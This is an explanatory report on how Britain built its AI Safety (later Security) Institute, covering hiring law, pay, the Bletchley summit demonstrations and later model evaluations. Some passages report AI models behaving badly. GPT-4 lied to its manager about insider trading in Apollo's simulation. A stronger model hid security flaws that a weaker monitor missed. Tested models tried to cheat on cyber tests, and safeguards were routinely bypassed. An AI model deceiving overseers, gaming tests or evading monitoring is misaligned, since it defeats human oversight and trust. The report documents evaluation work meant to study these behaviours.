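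The most recent public figure is "over 100 technical staff", from the AI Security Institute's home page in October 2026. That number may have been out of date, because the page still listed the institute as part of DSIT, which Burnham had dissolved in July. The best estimate for 2026 is 200 to 250 people in total, somewhat more than 100 of them technical.

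## How did the civil service recruit and pay AI researchers?

DSIT hired many of its AI researchers without the open competition that the law normally requires, usually for up to two years at a time. It roughly doubled their basic civil service salaries with a special allowance. Most technical posts at the institute paid between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which was high for a civil servant but low for a researcher at a leading AI company.

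### The law on civil service jobs

In 1854 the Northcote-Trevelyan report recommended that the civil service choose people on merit instead of through personal connections. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 made this a legal duty by requiring departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. In practice, they have to advertise the job, assess candidates against the criteria in the advert and offer the job to whoever comes top.

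Civil service competitions were much slower than the hiring process familiar to the people the Taskforce wanted. Recruits in their field normally go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). When the AI Security Institute advertised for a director in June 2026, applicants had to send a CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates then faced a "fireside chat", a take-home task, an exercise with staff, a panel interview and security checks. A good researcher could have accepted a company's offer long before this process ended.

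Section 12 of the Act allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt appointments from competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission has drawn up ten exceptions, including one for temporary appointments to meet urgent or short-term needs and one for secondments. Departments must record secondments as exceptions even if they chose the person through a full competition.

There is also an exception for highly specialist skills, which departments seldom use even though it seems well suited to AI researchers. The Civil Service Commission (2025) reported that only five of the 461 requests it considered in 2024–25 relied on it.

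Departments can approve most exceptions themselves, for up to two years. They need the Commission's permission if the job is at director level (Pay Band 2) or above, or if it pays as much as a director's job. Kate Owen, then the Commission's interim chief executive, put that salary threshold at £97,000 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. It rose to £98,000 in April 2024. The threshold applies at any grade, so DSIT could need permission to hire an AI researcher who managed nobody. It also applies to secondees whose own employers pay their salaries.

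### Permission for whole groups of posts

A department normally has to get the Commission's approval for each person separately. A class approval, which it can get before it knows whom it will appoint, lets it fill a set number of posts under agreed conditions.

DSIT obtained a class approval for the Taskforce in 2023, before the Bletchley summit. According to the Civil Service Commission's annual report (2024), DSIT had asked to bring in secondees with skills the civil service did not usually have. The posts were urgent, and nobody knew how long the government would need them. The Commission allowed a "defined number" of appointments at or above the director-level salary, but its report does not give the number.

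The Commission gave a slightly different account in January 2026, writing that the institute had approached it in 2024 and that the two had then piloted class approvals as a "novel approach". The Commission was more likely describing a second arrangement than getting the year wrong. The 2023 request was for secondments, while the institute's later appointments under class approvals include many people whom the government employed directly.

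The pilot started with a few posts. The Commission set conditions on the type of job and how people were selected, and required technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported back on the people it hired, and the Commission then let it hire more. The Commission called this "earned autonomy" and has since offered the same approach to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals across government in 2024–25, including one for Australians on secondment to Britain's nuclear submarine programme.

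Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said the process had enabled it to compete successfully for people in demand around the world. But she and the Commission were describing their own work, and the account includes no figures for how long hiring took after the change, so it is unclear how close the institute came to the one-week standard.

### The appointments in 2025

The institute used these group approvals to hire its 15 appointees on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list, which has 33 entries in all.

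| Type of work | Job titles | People |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Research engineers, software engineers and their leads or managers | 7 |
| Research | Research lead, senior research scientist, societal resilience data scientist | 3 |
| Heads of teams | Head of testing, head of alignment | 2 |
| Other | Technical engagement lead, technical programme manager, chief information security officer | 3 |

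All 15 temporary appointments on the list are in Pay Band 2. The band can indicate salary alone, so the software engineers on the list did not necessarily have management roles. The other 18 entries, mostly lawyers and academics, are all secondments. Of the organisations on the list, only the institute used a group approval to employ people directly.

The exception for temporary appointments suited the institute less and less well. DSIT had argued that the work was urgent and that the government lacked the skills. The work was clearly urgent in 2023, when the Taskforce was preparing for a summit. By 2025 the institute was well over a year old, and it was using the same exception to hire a head of testing and a chief information security officer, jobs that an institute testing AI models will need to fill for as long as it exists.

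To keep someone after two years, the institute can ask the Commission for an extension, or make the job permanent if the Commission approves the process for assessing the person. Otherwise it must hold a full competition, which the current jobholder could lose.

The list leaves out lower-paid staff and people whose names the government keeps confidential. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request about 4 July to 19 August 2024 provides some evidence about the lower-paid staff. DSIT gave the total as 14 appointments by exception but listed 15 posts. Five of these were technical jobs at the institute, all below the senior civil service. DSIT withheld the names of the people in them.

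The Civil Service Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves individually. Its *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists eight from DSIT for October 2025. All are secondments of a year or less, and none is labelled as a post at the institute. This is only one month, but it suggests that the institute by then rarely needed to request exceptions for individuals.

### Did exceptions weaken open hiring?

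Exceptions make it easier for ministers and managers to give jobs to people they already know. Better candidates may never hear about the job, and the public has to trust that the department chose well. People raised these worries in the summer of 2024, after the new government had used exceptions to appoint people with links to the Labour Party. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* reported that exceptions made up about 7% of all civil service appointments in 2023–24.

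The row led to closer scrutiny of the rules that DSIT was using to hire AI researchers, although it was not about the researchers themselves. In August 2024 Gisela Stuart, the head of the Civil Service Commission, asked 70 departments and other organisations about the exceptions they had approved for themselves in July and August. The Commission published the results that November in its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). Departments had made 550 such appointments, about half as many as the Commission would have expected. The Commission found only two breaches of its rules, both minor record-keeping problems at the Foreign Office, and said it was largely satisfied.

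The Civil Service Commission also found that some departments had approved appointments for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. Others had justified exceptions by pointing to their budgets or limits on staff numbers, which the Commission said were unlikely to be relevant. Its six recommendations included keeping a record of how the department had found each person and what would happen when the appointment ended. The Commission asked about progress in December 2025. About half the organisations had fully adopted the recommendations and the rest had adopted them in part, according to the Commission's *Exceptions*.

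The review covered only appointments that departments could make without the Commission's permission. The institute's lower-paid recruits from those two months were within its scope, but the better-paid people hired under class approvals were not. The review is therefore of little use in addressing concerns about the institute's most senior technical staff.

Owen defended exceptions mainly on practical grounds. She wrote that the government sometimes needs skills urgently or for a fixed period, as it did when it hired large numbers of people for COVID-19 testing and tracing, and that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in fields such as AI. She added that people hired by exception must follow the same code of impartiality and honesty as other civil servants. In the 2026 account, she said the Commission had helped the institute by using judgement and flexibility, without lowering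 its standards.

The Commission almost never refuses a request. In 2023–24 it approved 402 of 403. The next year it considered 126 requests for new appointments at or above the director-level threshold and refused none, though it approved 12 only in part. Departments often consult the Commission before applying, so it may discourage some weak requests early. But the published figures offer little evidence that it would have stopped DSIT from hiring someone unsuitable.

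A better defence of the AI Safety Institute is that it advertised many of these jobs. One advert in April 2024 and another in May gave the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)". The wording is off-putting, but it describes the job's legal status, and people outside the institute's circle could still find the adverts and apply. Candidates also had technical interviews, so the process was much closer to an open competition than to a minister choosing a party colleague.

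Even when jobs were advertised, a researcher who already knew Hogarth or Rajkumar would have had a clear head start, because AI safety is a small field and the two had approached candidates personally in 2023. When it recruited a director in 2026, the institute returned to the normal method and promised a fair and open competition.

### Salaries and allowances

The Taskforce does not appear to have published salaries for its 2023 posts. The class approval shows that some were worth at least £97,000, but secondees' usual employers could have paid some or all of that.

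The salary figures for 2024 are much clearer. The April post paid £105,000 to £135,000 for an appointment of 12 to 24 months. In May, the AI Safety Institute offered £85,000 to £135,000 for another post. In June, DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) listed a salary of £65,000 to £135,000, depending on the successful candidate's level.

These salaries combined ordinary civil service pay with a "technical talent allowance". A 2025 advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, sets out the whole scale:

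| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance let DSIT pay researchers more without raising the salaries of everyone else at the same grade. According to the advert, the job was outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff because it required deep expertise in frontier AI safety.

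The Commission evidently counts the allowance when it decides whether a job is above its threshold, because its list of well-paid appointments includes research engineers and software engineers, even though no base salary on the scale comes near £98,000. The highest salary at level 4 was £3,000 below the 2024 threshold, and the lowest at level 5 was £7,000 above it. DSIT could therefore approve level 4 hires itself but needed the Commission's permission at level 5. The pay levels may not have been set with the threshold in mind, but this arrangement was convenient for a team trying to hire quickly.

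The allowance did not count towards a pension. The government pays 28.97% of base salary into the civil service scheme, so someone on £145,000 including the allowance would get a contribution of about £20,000. A director on £100,000, all of it base pay, would get £28,970.

The institute's researchers were still very well paid by civil service standards. The UK government's *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024) gives a range of £76,000 to £117,800 for deputy directors, who are senior managers. A level 6 engineer would earn more than any of them. In 2026 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a deputy director to run its hiring and operations at £81,000 to £117,800, which meant the deputy director would be recruiting people with higher salaries than their own.

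The institute's director could earn less than some of its researchers. The June 2026 advert for a director, who would lead the institute jointly with the chief research officer, offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. The minimum was £5,000 less than the minimum for a level 5 researcher.

Technical pay rose very little after 2024. The 2025 scale had the same totals for levels 3 to 6 as the adverts of the previous summer. A later version increased the base salaries and cut the allowances, but most offers were still between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute could pay a few people more. AISI said in *Research Director* that senior technical staff generally earned £105,000 to £145,000, but that it would consider more for the director's post.

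AI companies paid much more than the Taskforce. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the Taskforce wrote in October 2023, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. It said pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", but did not quantify the difference. Any single figure would be misleading, because company pay varied greatly with seniority and often included shares. A researcher who left a company for the government could lose part of their salary and the chance of a large gain on shares.

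### What the government offered besides money

The Taskforce aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It told candidates that this was a step towards holding AI companies to account. Its LinkedIn advert for a senior research engineer asked for people who cared deeply about how their work affected society and had excellent knowledge of the latest models.

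The Taskforce also promised computing power, which academics often lack. In the same month, it said it had helped launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that was expected to be among the most powerful in Europe. Isambard-AI had not yet been built, so the first recruits had to trust that some of the promised computing power would arrive later.

By 2026 the institute had more to offer candidates. In its advert for a director, it described direct access to advanced AI models, which it had tested before their public release. University researchers seldom get such access. The institute's staff could work on models from several companies, while people at an AI company usually see only their own company's unreleased models.

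Influence had also become a larger part of the pitch. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, the AI Security Institute told candidates they would be in "the heart of the UK government" with direct lines to the prime minister's office. A researcher who wanted to change government policy could find that access more attractive than a higher salary.

Besides advertising and approaching candidates personally, the Taskforce had a public form that researchers could fill in to express interest.

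Recruits did not have to be British. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, although its other jobs follow the normal civil service nationality rules. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle for people new to Britain, because the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but an American who moved to London for a two-year contract might reach the end of it before qualifying for secret work.

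The institute's job adverts show what it thought would attract people, which may differ from why they came. The growth of its technical staff is better evidence that the whole offer worked, but it does not prove that every recruit accepted less money for the sake of the mission. Several early recruits came from universities and non-profits, where £105,000 would have been a large salary, so some may have got a pay rise. People who left AI companies gave up the most money, and they also exchanged permanent jobs for ones that might end in two years.

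## What could the team test before the Bletchley summit?

By 30 October 2023, when the Taskforce was 18 weeks old, it could run experiments on publicly available AI models, though it relied on outside organisations for much of the work. It had not reported testing any unreleased model. At the summit it demonstrated what existing models could do, and governments and companies agreed to cooperate on testing future ones. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that this testing had begun.

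### What the companies had promised

Anyone can question a released model through a chatbot, and a tester with early access can do so before release. Deeper access lets a tester fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or study what happens inside it as it produces an answer. Hogarth wanted people who could do this deeper work. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he told peers that assessing a model's risk to cybersecurity took expertise in fine-tuning it and extending its abilities.

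The companies' promise in June was much vaguer. Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Priority access could have meant little more than being served before other customers for a product already on sale. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

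By early September the Frontier AI Taskforce was calling the promise "deep model access". But at the end of that month officials were still negotiating to examine how the models worked internally, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), which relayed a Financial Times report. The companies worried about revealing commercial secrets and attracting cyberattacks, and had no legal duty to agree. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* noted that a deal would be the first time AI companies had shown a government the inner workings of their technology.

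The government's statements that autumn are hard to reconcile on whether it already had access to the companies' models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Four days later the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that it had been working with them since June "to secure this world first model access", which suggests the work was unfinished. Ministers then said in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that they would ask the companies to extend their pledge to the new institute.

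The companies may have provided some extra access to existing models while talks continued about unreleased ones. That would fit all three statements, but the government did not explain what it had received. The only model named in public accounts of the summit demonstrations is GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March.

### Computing power

The Taskforce made its first computing arrangements with No 10 Data Science, a team of data specialists in Downing Street. The Taskforce wanted enough computing power to fine-tune models and do interpretability research, the study of how models work internally. It did not publish how much it received.

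Isambard-AI, the planned Bristol supercomputer, would come too late for the summit. The Frontier AI Taskforce expected it to have thousands of advanced chips and hoped it would narrow the "compute divide" between companies and public researchers. DSIT later promised the institute priority access to the national computing programme that included Isambard-AI.

Even with more computing power, the Taskforce could not have run GPT-4 on a government computer without OpenAI's help, because customers used the model over the internet and could not download it. A public supercomputer was most useful for open models such as Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and alter.

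### The 11 partners

By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later described what five of them contributed to its work for the summit. The two progress reports describe the tasks of most of the others.

| Partner | Work before the summit |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals (later METR) | Risks just beyond the current frontier, including AI systems that act on their own |
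| RAND | Research on the same risks, with a team under Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton |
| Redwood Research | Using a weaker AI model to check a stronger one |
| Apollo Research | Deception and loss of human control |
| Trail of Bits | Cyberattacks |
| Faculty | Ways around models' safeguards |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of social effects, through two secondees |
| Center for AI Safety | Links with the wider scientific community |
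| OpenMined | Software for safety research across governments and other organisations |
| Gryphon Scientific | No task in the progress reports; the company specialised in biosecurity |
| Advai | No task in the progress reports |

The Taskforce called all of these outside organisations partners, although some were companies that sold testing or advice and others were non-profits. Its progress reports don't include contract values, so they don't show how much of the £100 million these organisations received.

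### The demonstrations

The Taskforce opened the summit on 1 November with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Two days earlier, it had predicted that they would be the "most compelling and nuanced" presentations of frontier AI risks by any government. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, and "not to present robust evaluations research".

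**Misuse.** Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into tasks, such as finding a weakness in software and smuggling out data, and scored language models against human experts on each one. It concluded that existing models might help a novice with a limited number of them. But the scores relied on experts' judgement, and nobody measured how well people did without a model, so the work could not show how much difference a model made. Researchers also asked a model to invent a social media user who could spread disinformation on a simulated network. The invented user was highly convincing, and they thought someone could produce thousands more with little effort.

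The research also compared language models with web search. The two mostly provided similar information, though the models were sometimes faster. In a few cases a model could also coach a user through a problem, which a search engine could not do. The AI Safety Institute added that models were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off. It did not name a partner for this work.

Faculty's findings on safeguards were stronger. Its researchers used basic prompts to get past a model's safeguards immediately and obtain help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and in some cases the safeguards did not respond to a harmful request at all. A single success proves that someone can get around a safeguard, but not that the answer would help them do much damage.

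The Taskforce's researchers tested a series of language models on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Answering questions is very different from growing a pathogen in a laboratory, but the institute predicted from this rapid improvement that future models would probably be much more capable in dangerous fields. Its later tests have confirmed this, at least in cybersecurity.

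The institute did not name the models in any of this misuse research. It is also unclear from its account which findings the Taskforce included in its ten minutes.

**Societal harm.** The Taskforce ran this experiment itself, repeating an earlier study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues. It used the same prompts on newer models and took the first 12 images from each. The newer models produced better pictures but still showed the stereotypes. When prompted for "a poor white person", some produced mostly non-white faces. Image generators such as DALL·E 3 were outside the government's own definition of frontier AI, so the experiment did not test the kind of system the Taskforce was set up to study.

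The second experiment was closer to the team's purpose. Researchers invented teenagers with different interests and family backgrounds, then had a language model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. The model advised a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents to become a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it gave that advice 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

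This is good evidence that one unnamed model changed its advice according to parents' wealth. But the AI Safety Institute offered it as an example and did not publish an average across all the invented teenagers. The experiment also could not show whether real teenagers would follow the advice.

**Loss of human control.** Three outside groups supplied the material. METR, formerly ARC Evals, showed an AI agent, a system that can plan and take a series of actions with little human help. Its only instruction was to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the experiment. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a deceptive email, but it did not complete all the steps to set up an email account and a fake university website. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged that such agents regularly got stuck and were not good enough to fool people.

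Apollo Research's demonstration got more attention. Members of the Taskforce presented it, but Apollo had done the research, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. In a simulation, GPT-4 managed a fictional company's investments. The researchers told it that insider trading was illegal, then sent it messages from invented colleagues. One colleague warned that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed on a secret tip about a merger.

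The model bought the shares 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had inside information, it often lied, after reasoning in a private notepad that it was better not to admit it. Apollo Research emphasised in *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the behaviour occurred "consistently". The AI Safety Institute emphasised that this was a single example, which could not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use. Both points are fair. Apollo showed that a model already on the market could deceive its user without being told to, but it had designed the situation to put the model under pressure.

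Redwood Research tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The stronger model wrote code with deliberate security flaws, and the weaker model, which was used to look for them, missed about half. The institute concluded that current methods of oversight were insufficient. Missing half the flaws is plainly not good enough for a security check, but a simple experiment with one method can't support a conclusion about current methods in general.

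The AI Safety Institute mentioned the session on unpredictable progress but did not describe it, so it is unclear who prepared it or which models they used. Delegates discussed the same subject that day in a group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They thought AI's abilities would very likely continue to surprise people, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

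Delegates at the other discussions reached fairly cautious conclusions, about as strong as the demonstrations could justify. They thought the latest models made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to do harm, and that people could still control existing systems relatively easily. They also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

### How much was the Taskforce's own work?

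The institute's account covers nine main pieces of research. Five involved a named partner, three appear to have been the Taskforce's own, and the ninth, the comparison with web search, could have been either. The partners also did the harder technical work. METR, Apollo and Redwood had to build settings in which models could act, while the Taskforce's three projects mostly involved prompting models and analysing the results.

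Some of the partners' material already existed. METR had published a report on its agents and added some unpublished work for the summit. The Taskforce was therefore partly a testing team, but it also selected other people's research and presented it to ministers.

Working with partners was a sensible way to use 18 weeks. Hogarth had only about ten expert researchers in September and could not have recreated METR's or Trail of Bits' expertise by November. But the Taskforce's purpose was to give the government its own ability to test AI, and at the time of the summit it still depended on its partners for most of that ability. The government continued to rely on outside help as it hired more researchers, and by February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 22 partners.

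### The discussion paper and the intelligence assessment

DSIT also published a discussion paper on frontier AI shortly before the summit, dated 25 October, the day before Sunak presented it in his speech. Its annexes included possible scenarios for AI in 2030. DSIT stated that the paper was not government policy.

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) mainly reviews existing research and does not present results from the Taskforce's tests. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano from the Taskforce's advisory board, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about some claims for AI. It groups the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It also acknowledges that some experts thought some of these risks were overstated, and that it concentrated on the evidence for risk.

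Researchers and users often found abilities that earlier tests had missed. They could also make a released model more capable by writing better prompts, giving it tools such as a web browser, or adding software that helped it plan and correct its mistakes. These improvements cost much less than training a new model. A government that tested a model before release could therefore underestimate what people would do with it a few months later.

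Sunak called publication "highly unusual" because the material included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Hogarth later wrote that the discussion paper included "previously classified information". Neither identified which passages had been secret. The assessment gave the government's warnings more authority and supported its argument that only states could judge threats to national security. Outsiders could not see the intelligence behind the assessment, so it was harder for them to check than the published research.

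Sunak used the papers to warn that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of it. He also said this was not something to lose sleep over.

### The Taskforce becomes an institute

In the same speech, Sunak announced that Britain would create an AI Safety Institute. He argued that governments should not leave companies to check their own products, and that it was too early to write laws for a technology that nobody fully understood.

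Sunak exaggerated when he said the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and by then it was working with his Taskforce. He was right that outside testing was rare and depended on the companies' permission.

The Taskforce became the institute on 2 November, the summit's second day. Hogarth remained chair, the Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and the advisory board moved too. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the Taskforce's other duties, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed with DSIT. These duties were close to the original purposes of the £100 million, but the institute kept only the safety work.

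DSIT gave the institute the job of testing advanced AI, doing basic safety research and sharing information. The institute would not certify a model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release it. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first areas for testing closely resembled the subjects of the demonstrations, except that the strength of safeguards took the place of unpredictable progress as a subject.

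Ministers called the institute permanent and planned to fund it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, provided it kept showing that it needed the money. It was not set up by an Act of Parliament, so a later government could change or close it without passing a law.

### The agreement on testing

The same day, governments and companies reached their agreement on testing. It was separate from the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including China, had recognised the risks of AI. China was not part of the testing agreement.

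The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The ten companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth later counted nine, probably because he treated Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind as one. The AI Security Institute has written of 11 countries, counting the EU as one.

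The agreement is recorded in a statement by the summit's chair about what participants had said, though people often describe these governments and companies as having signed it. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and acknowledged that models should be rigorously assessed before and after release. Governments planned to share results where they could do so safely.

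The agreement set no deadline for the companies and did not specify how much access they should give, or how long before a release they should give it. It did not require a company to delay releasing a model that did badly in testing. In his February report, Hogarth wrote that the companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", which is firmer than anything in the chair's statement.

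The wording was also awkward for Britain, because governments recognised a growing role in making sure that models "developed within their countries" were tested externally. Google DeepMind is based in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American. The UK government had left room for countries to work together, and for a government to protect its citizens from models released in its country, but the agreement did not give Britain a clear right to test an American model before release.

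In a press release, the UK government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies. Sunak went further, saying the public would no longer have to rely on firms "marking their own homework", according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. He accepted that the arrangement was voluntary and that governments would probably need "binding requirements" eventually, but he wanted to move quickly without new laws. Since then, the companies have often let the institute test models before release, though still by choice.

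Under the chair's statement, the institute was to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. The Taskforce had predicted that a few companies would finish training much more capable models in the first half of that year. On 5 February Hogarth reported that the institute had started testing models from leading companies before release, but he did not name the companies or the models.

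## What has the institute tested since, and on whose terms?

By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, some before release. AI was getting much better at cyberattacks and laboratory science, and the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But no British law requires companies to submit models for testing. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from the institute, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to delay the institute's access to others.

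### How an evaluation works

Many of the institute's cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a file or on a computer system, and the model has to find a way to read it, for example by exploiting a weakness in a program or breaking poor encryption.

A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to software called a scaffold, which lets it run commands, write programs and edit files. The model takes a step, receives the result and uses it to produce the next step, until it finds the flag or reaches its limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives limits of 2.5 million tokens for easier challenges and 50 million for harder ones.

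Marking is simple, because the flag is either right or wrong. In most of its tests the institute gives a model ten attempts at each task. If the model succeeds three times, its success rate on that task is 0.3, and its score on a set of tasks is the average of those rates. The AI Security Institute also calculates a standard error, which indicates how uncertain the score is. It divides the standard deviation of the task success rates, s, by the square root of the number of tasks, n:

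standard error = s / √n

For example, with 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.08, or eight percentage points. A gap of a few points between two models would then be very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Open-ended questions about chemistry and biology are harder to mark because an answer can be partly right. The institute uses a second model to mark the answers and compares a sample of its marks with those of human experts. In the institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024, the automatic marker accepted a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. It was much less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement, its agreement with the human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the human markers.

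The institute runs its tests on Inspect, software it wrote and released for free in April 2024. According to the institute's documentation, a task in Inspect combines a dataset of problems, one or more "solvers" and a scorer. The solvers control how the model works on a problem, for instance by making it reason first and then criticise its answer. Testers can run the same task on any company's model. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* included over 200 ready-made evaluations. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics were using the institute's tools.

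Outsiders can use Inspect to repeat the public tests. The institute keeps many of its own tasks private, partly to keep them out of models' training data and partly to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check some of the most important scores.

A score can also be too high or too low. In one set of cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to cheat by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Testers therefore have to read what a model did as well as check the flag. In another case, the institute spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold without changing the model, and the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, so the earlier score had understated what the model could do.

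### The first results

The institute published its first results in May 2024, covering five models that the public could already use. The institute tested them on 83 capture-the-flag challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and ten private ones written by its own experts. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges but made little progress on the university ones. The models did about as well on the private challenges, so their success was probably not due only to answers in their training data.

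The models also answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. Most models did about as well as human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. But the models' knowledge was uneven. When writing code for laboratory robots, for example, they sometimes invented functions that didn't exist.

The models were much weaker at long tasks. Two models completed 20% to 40% of the software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. None completed any of the longer tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours.

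The models did worst on the tests of their safeguards. The institute used simple attacks on four of them, and all four answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks didn't noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers may well have been accurate too.

The institute called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not name their developers. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside the institute knew whether it had received the companies' latest versions. Each developer got detailed findings about its own model, but the public could not use the results to choose a safer model.

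### Joint tests with the United States

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would test models together. In November the institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation of a named model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The two teams ran separate tests and compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The British institute used 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them private. The new model solved 36% of the apprentice-level challenges and the best older model solved 29%, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. The American team used 40 public challenges, and on these the best older model did better, solving 35% to the new model's 32.5%.

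These results don't really conflict, because both differences are small. Even if all 47 British challenges had been at apprentice level, a difference of seven percentage points would have amounted to only about three challenges. The clearest British result was in general reasoning, where the new model succeeded 47% of the time and the best older model 35%. In software engineering the scores were almost the same, at 66% and 64%.

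Both teams could routinely get around the safeguards they tested. They gave their findings to Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October, but the full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out four weeks after the release. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The British institute decided not to publish its biology results. In December the two institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1.

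### Two years of testing

In December 2025, the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined results from two years of tests. Models improved well beyond cybersecurity, where the share of apprentice-level tasks they could complete rose from 9% to 50%.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
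| Length of cyber task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts, 2022 | 60% above experts, 2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

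The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so the best models were getting about 61%. An experiment with people gives a better idea of whether such knowledge helps people in practice. The institute asked non-experts to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The uncertainty was large, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the model group did.

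This study is much stronger than the cyberattack research at Bletchley, which didn't compare people using a model with people working without one. But writing good instructions is only part of laboratory work. The institute also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gave few details.

The self-replication tests covered 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto other machines and stay there. The institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being instructed to.

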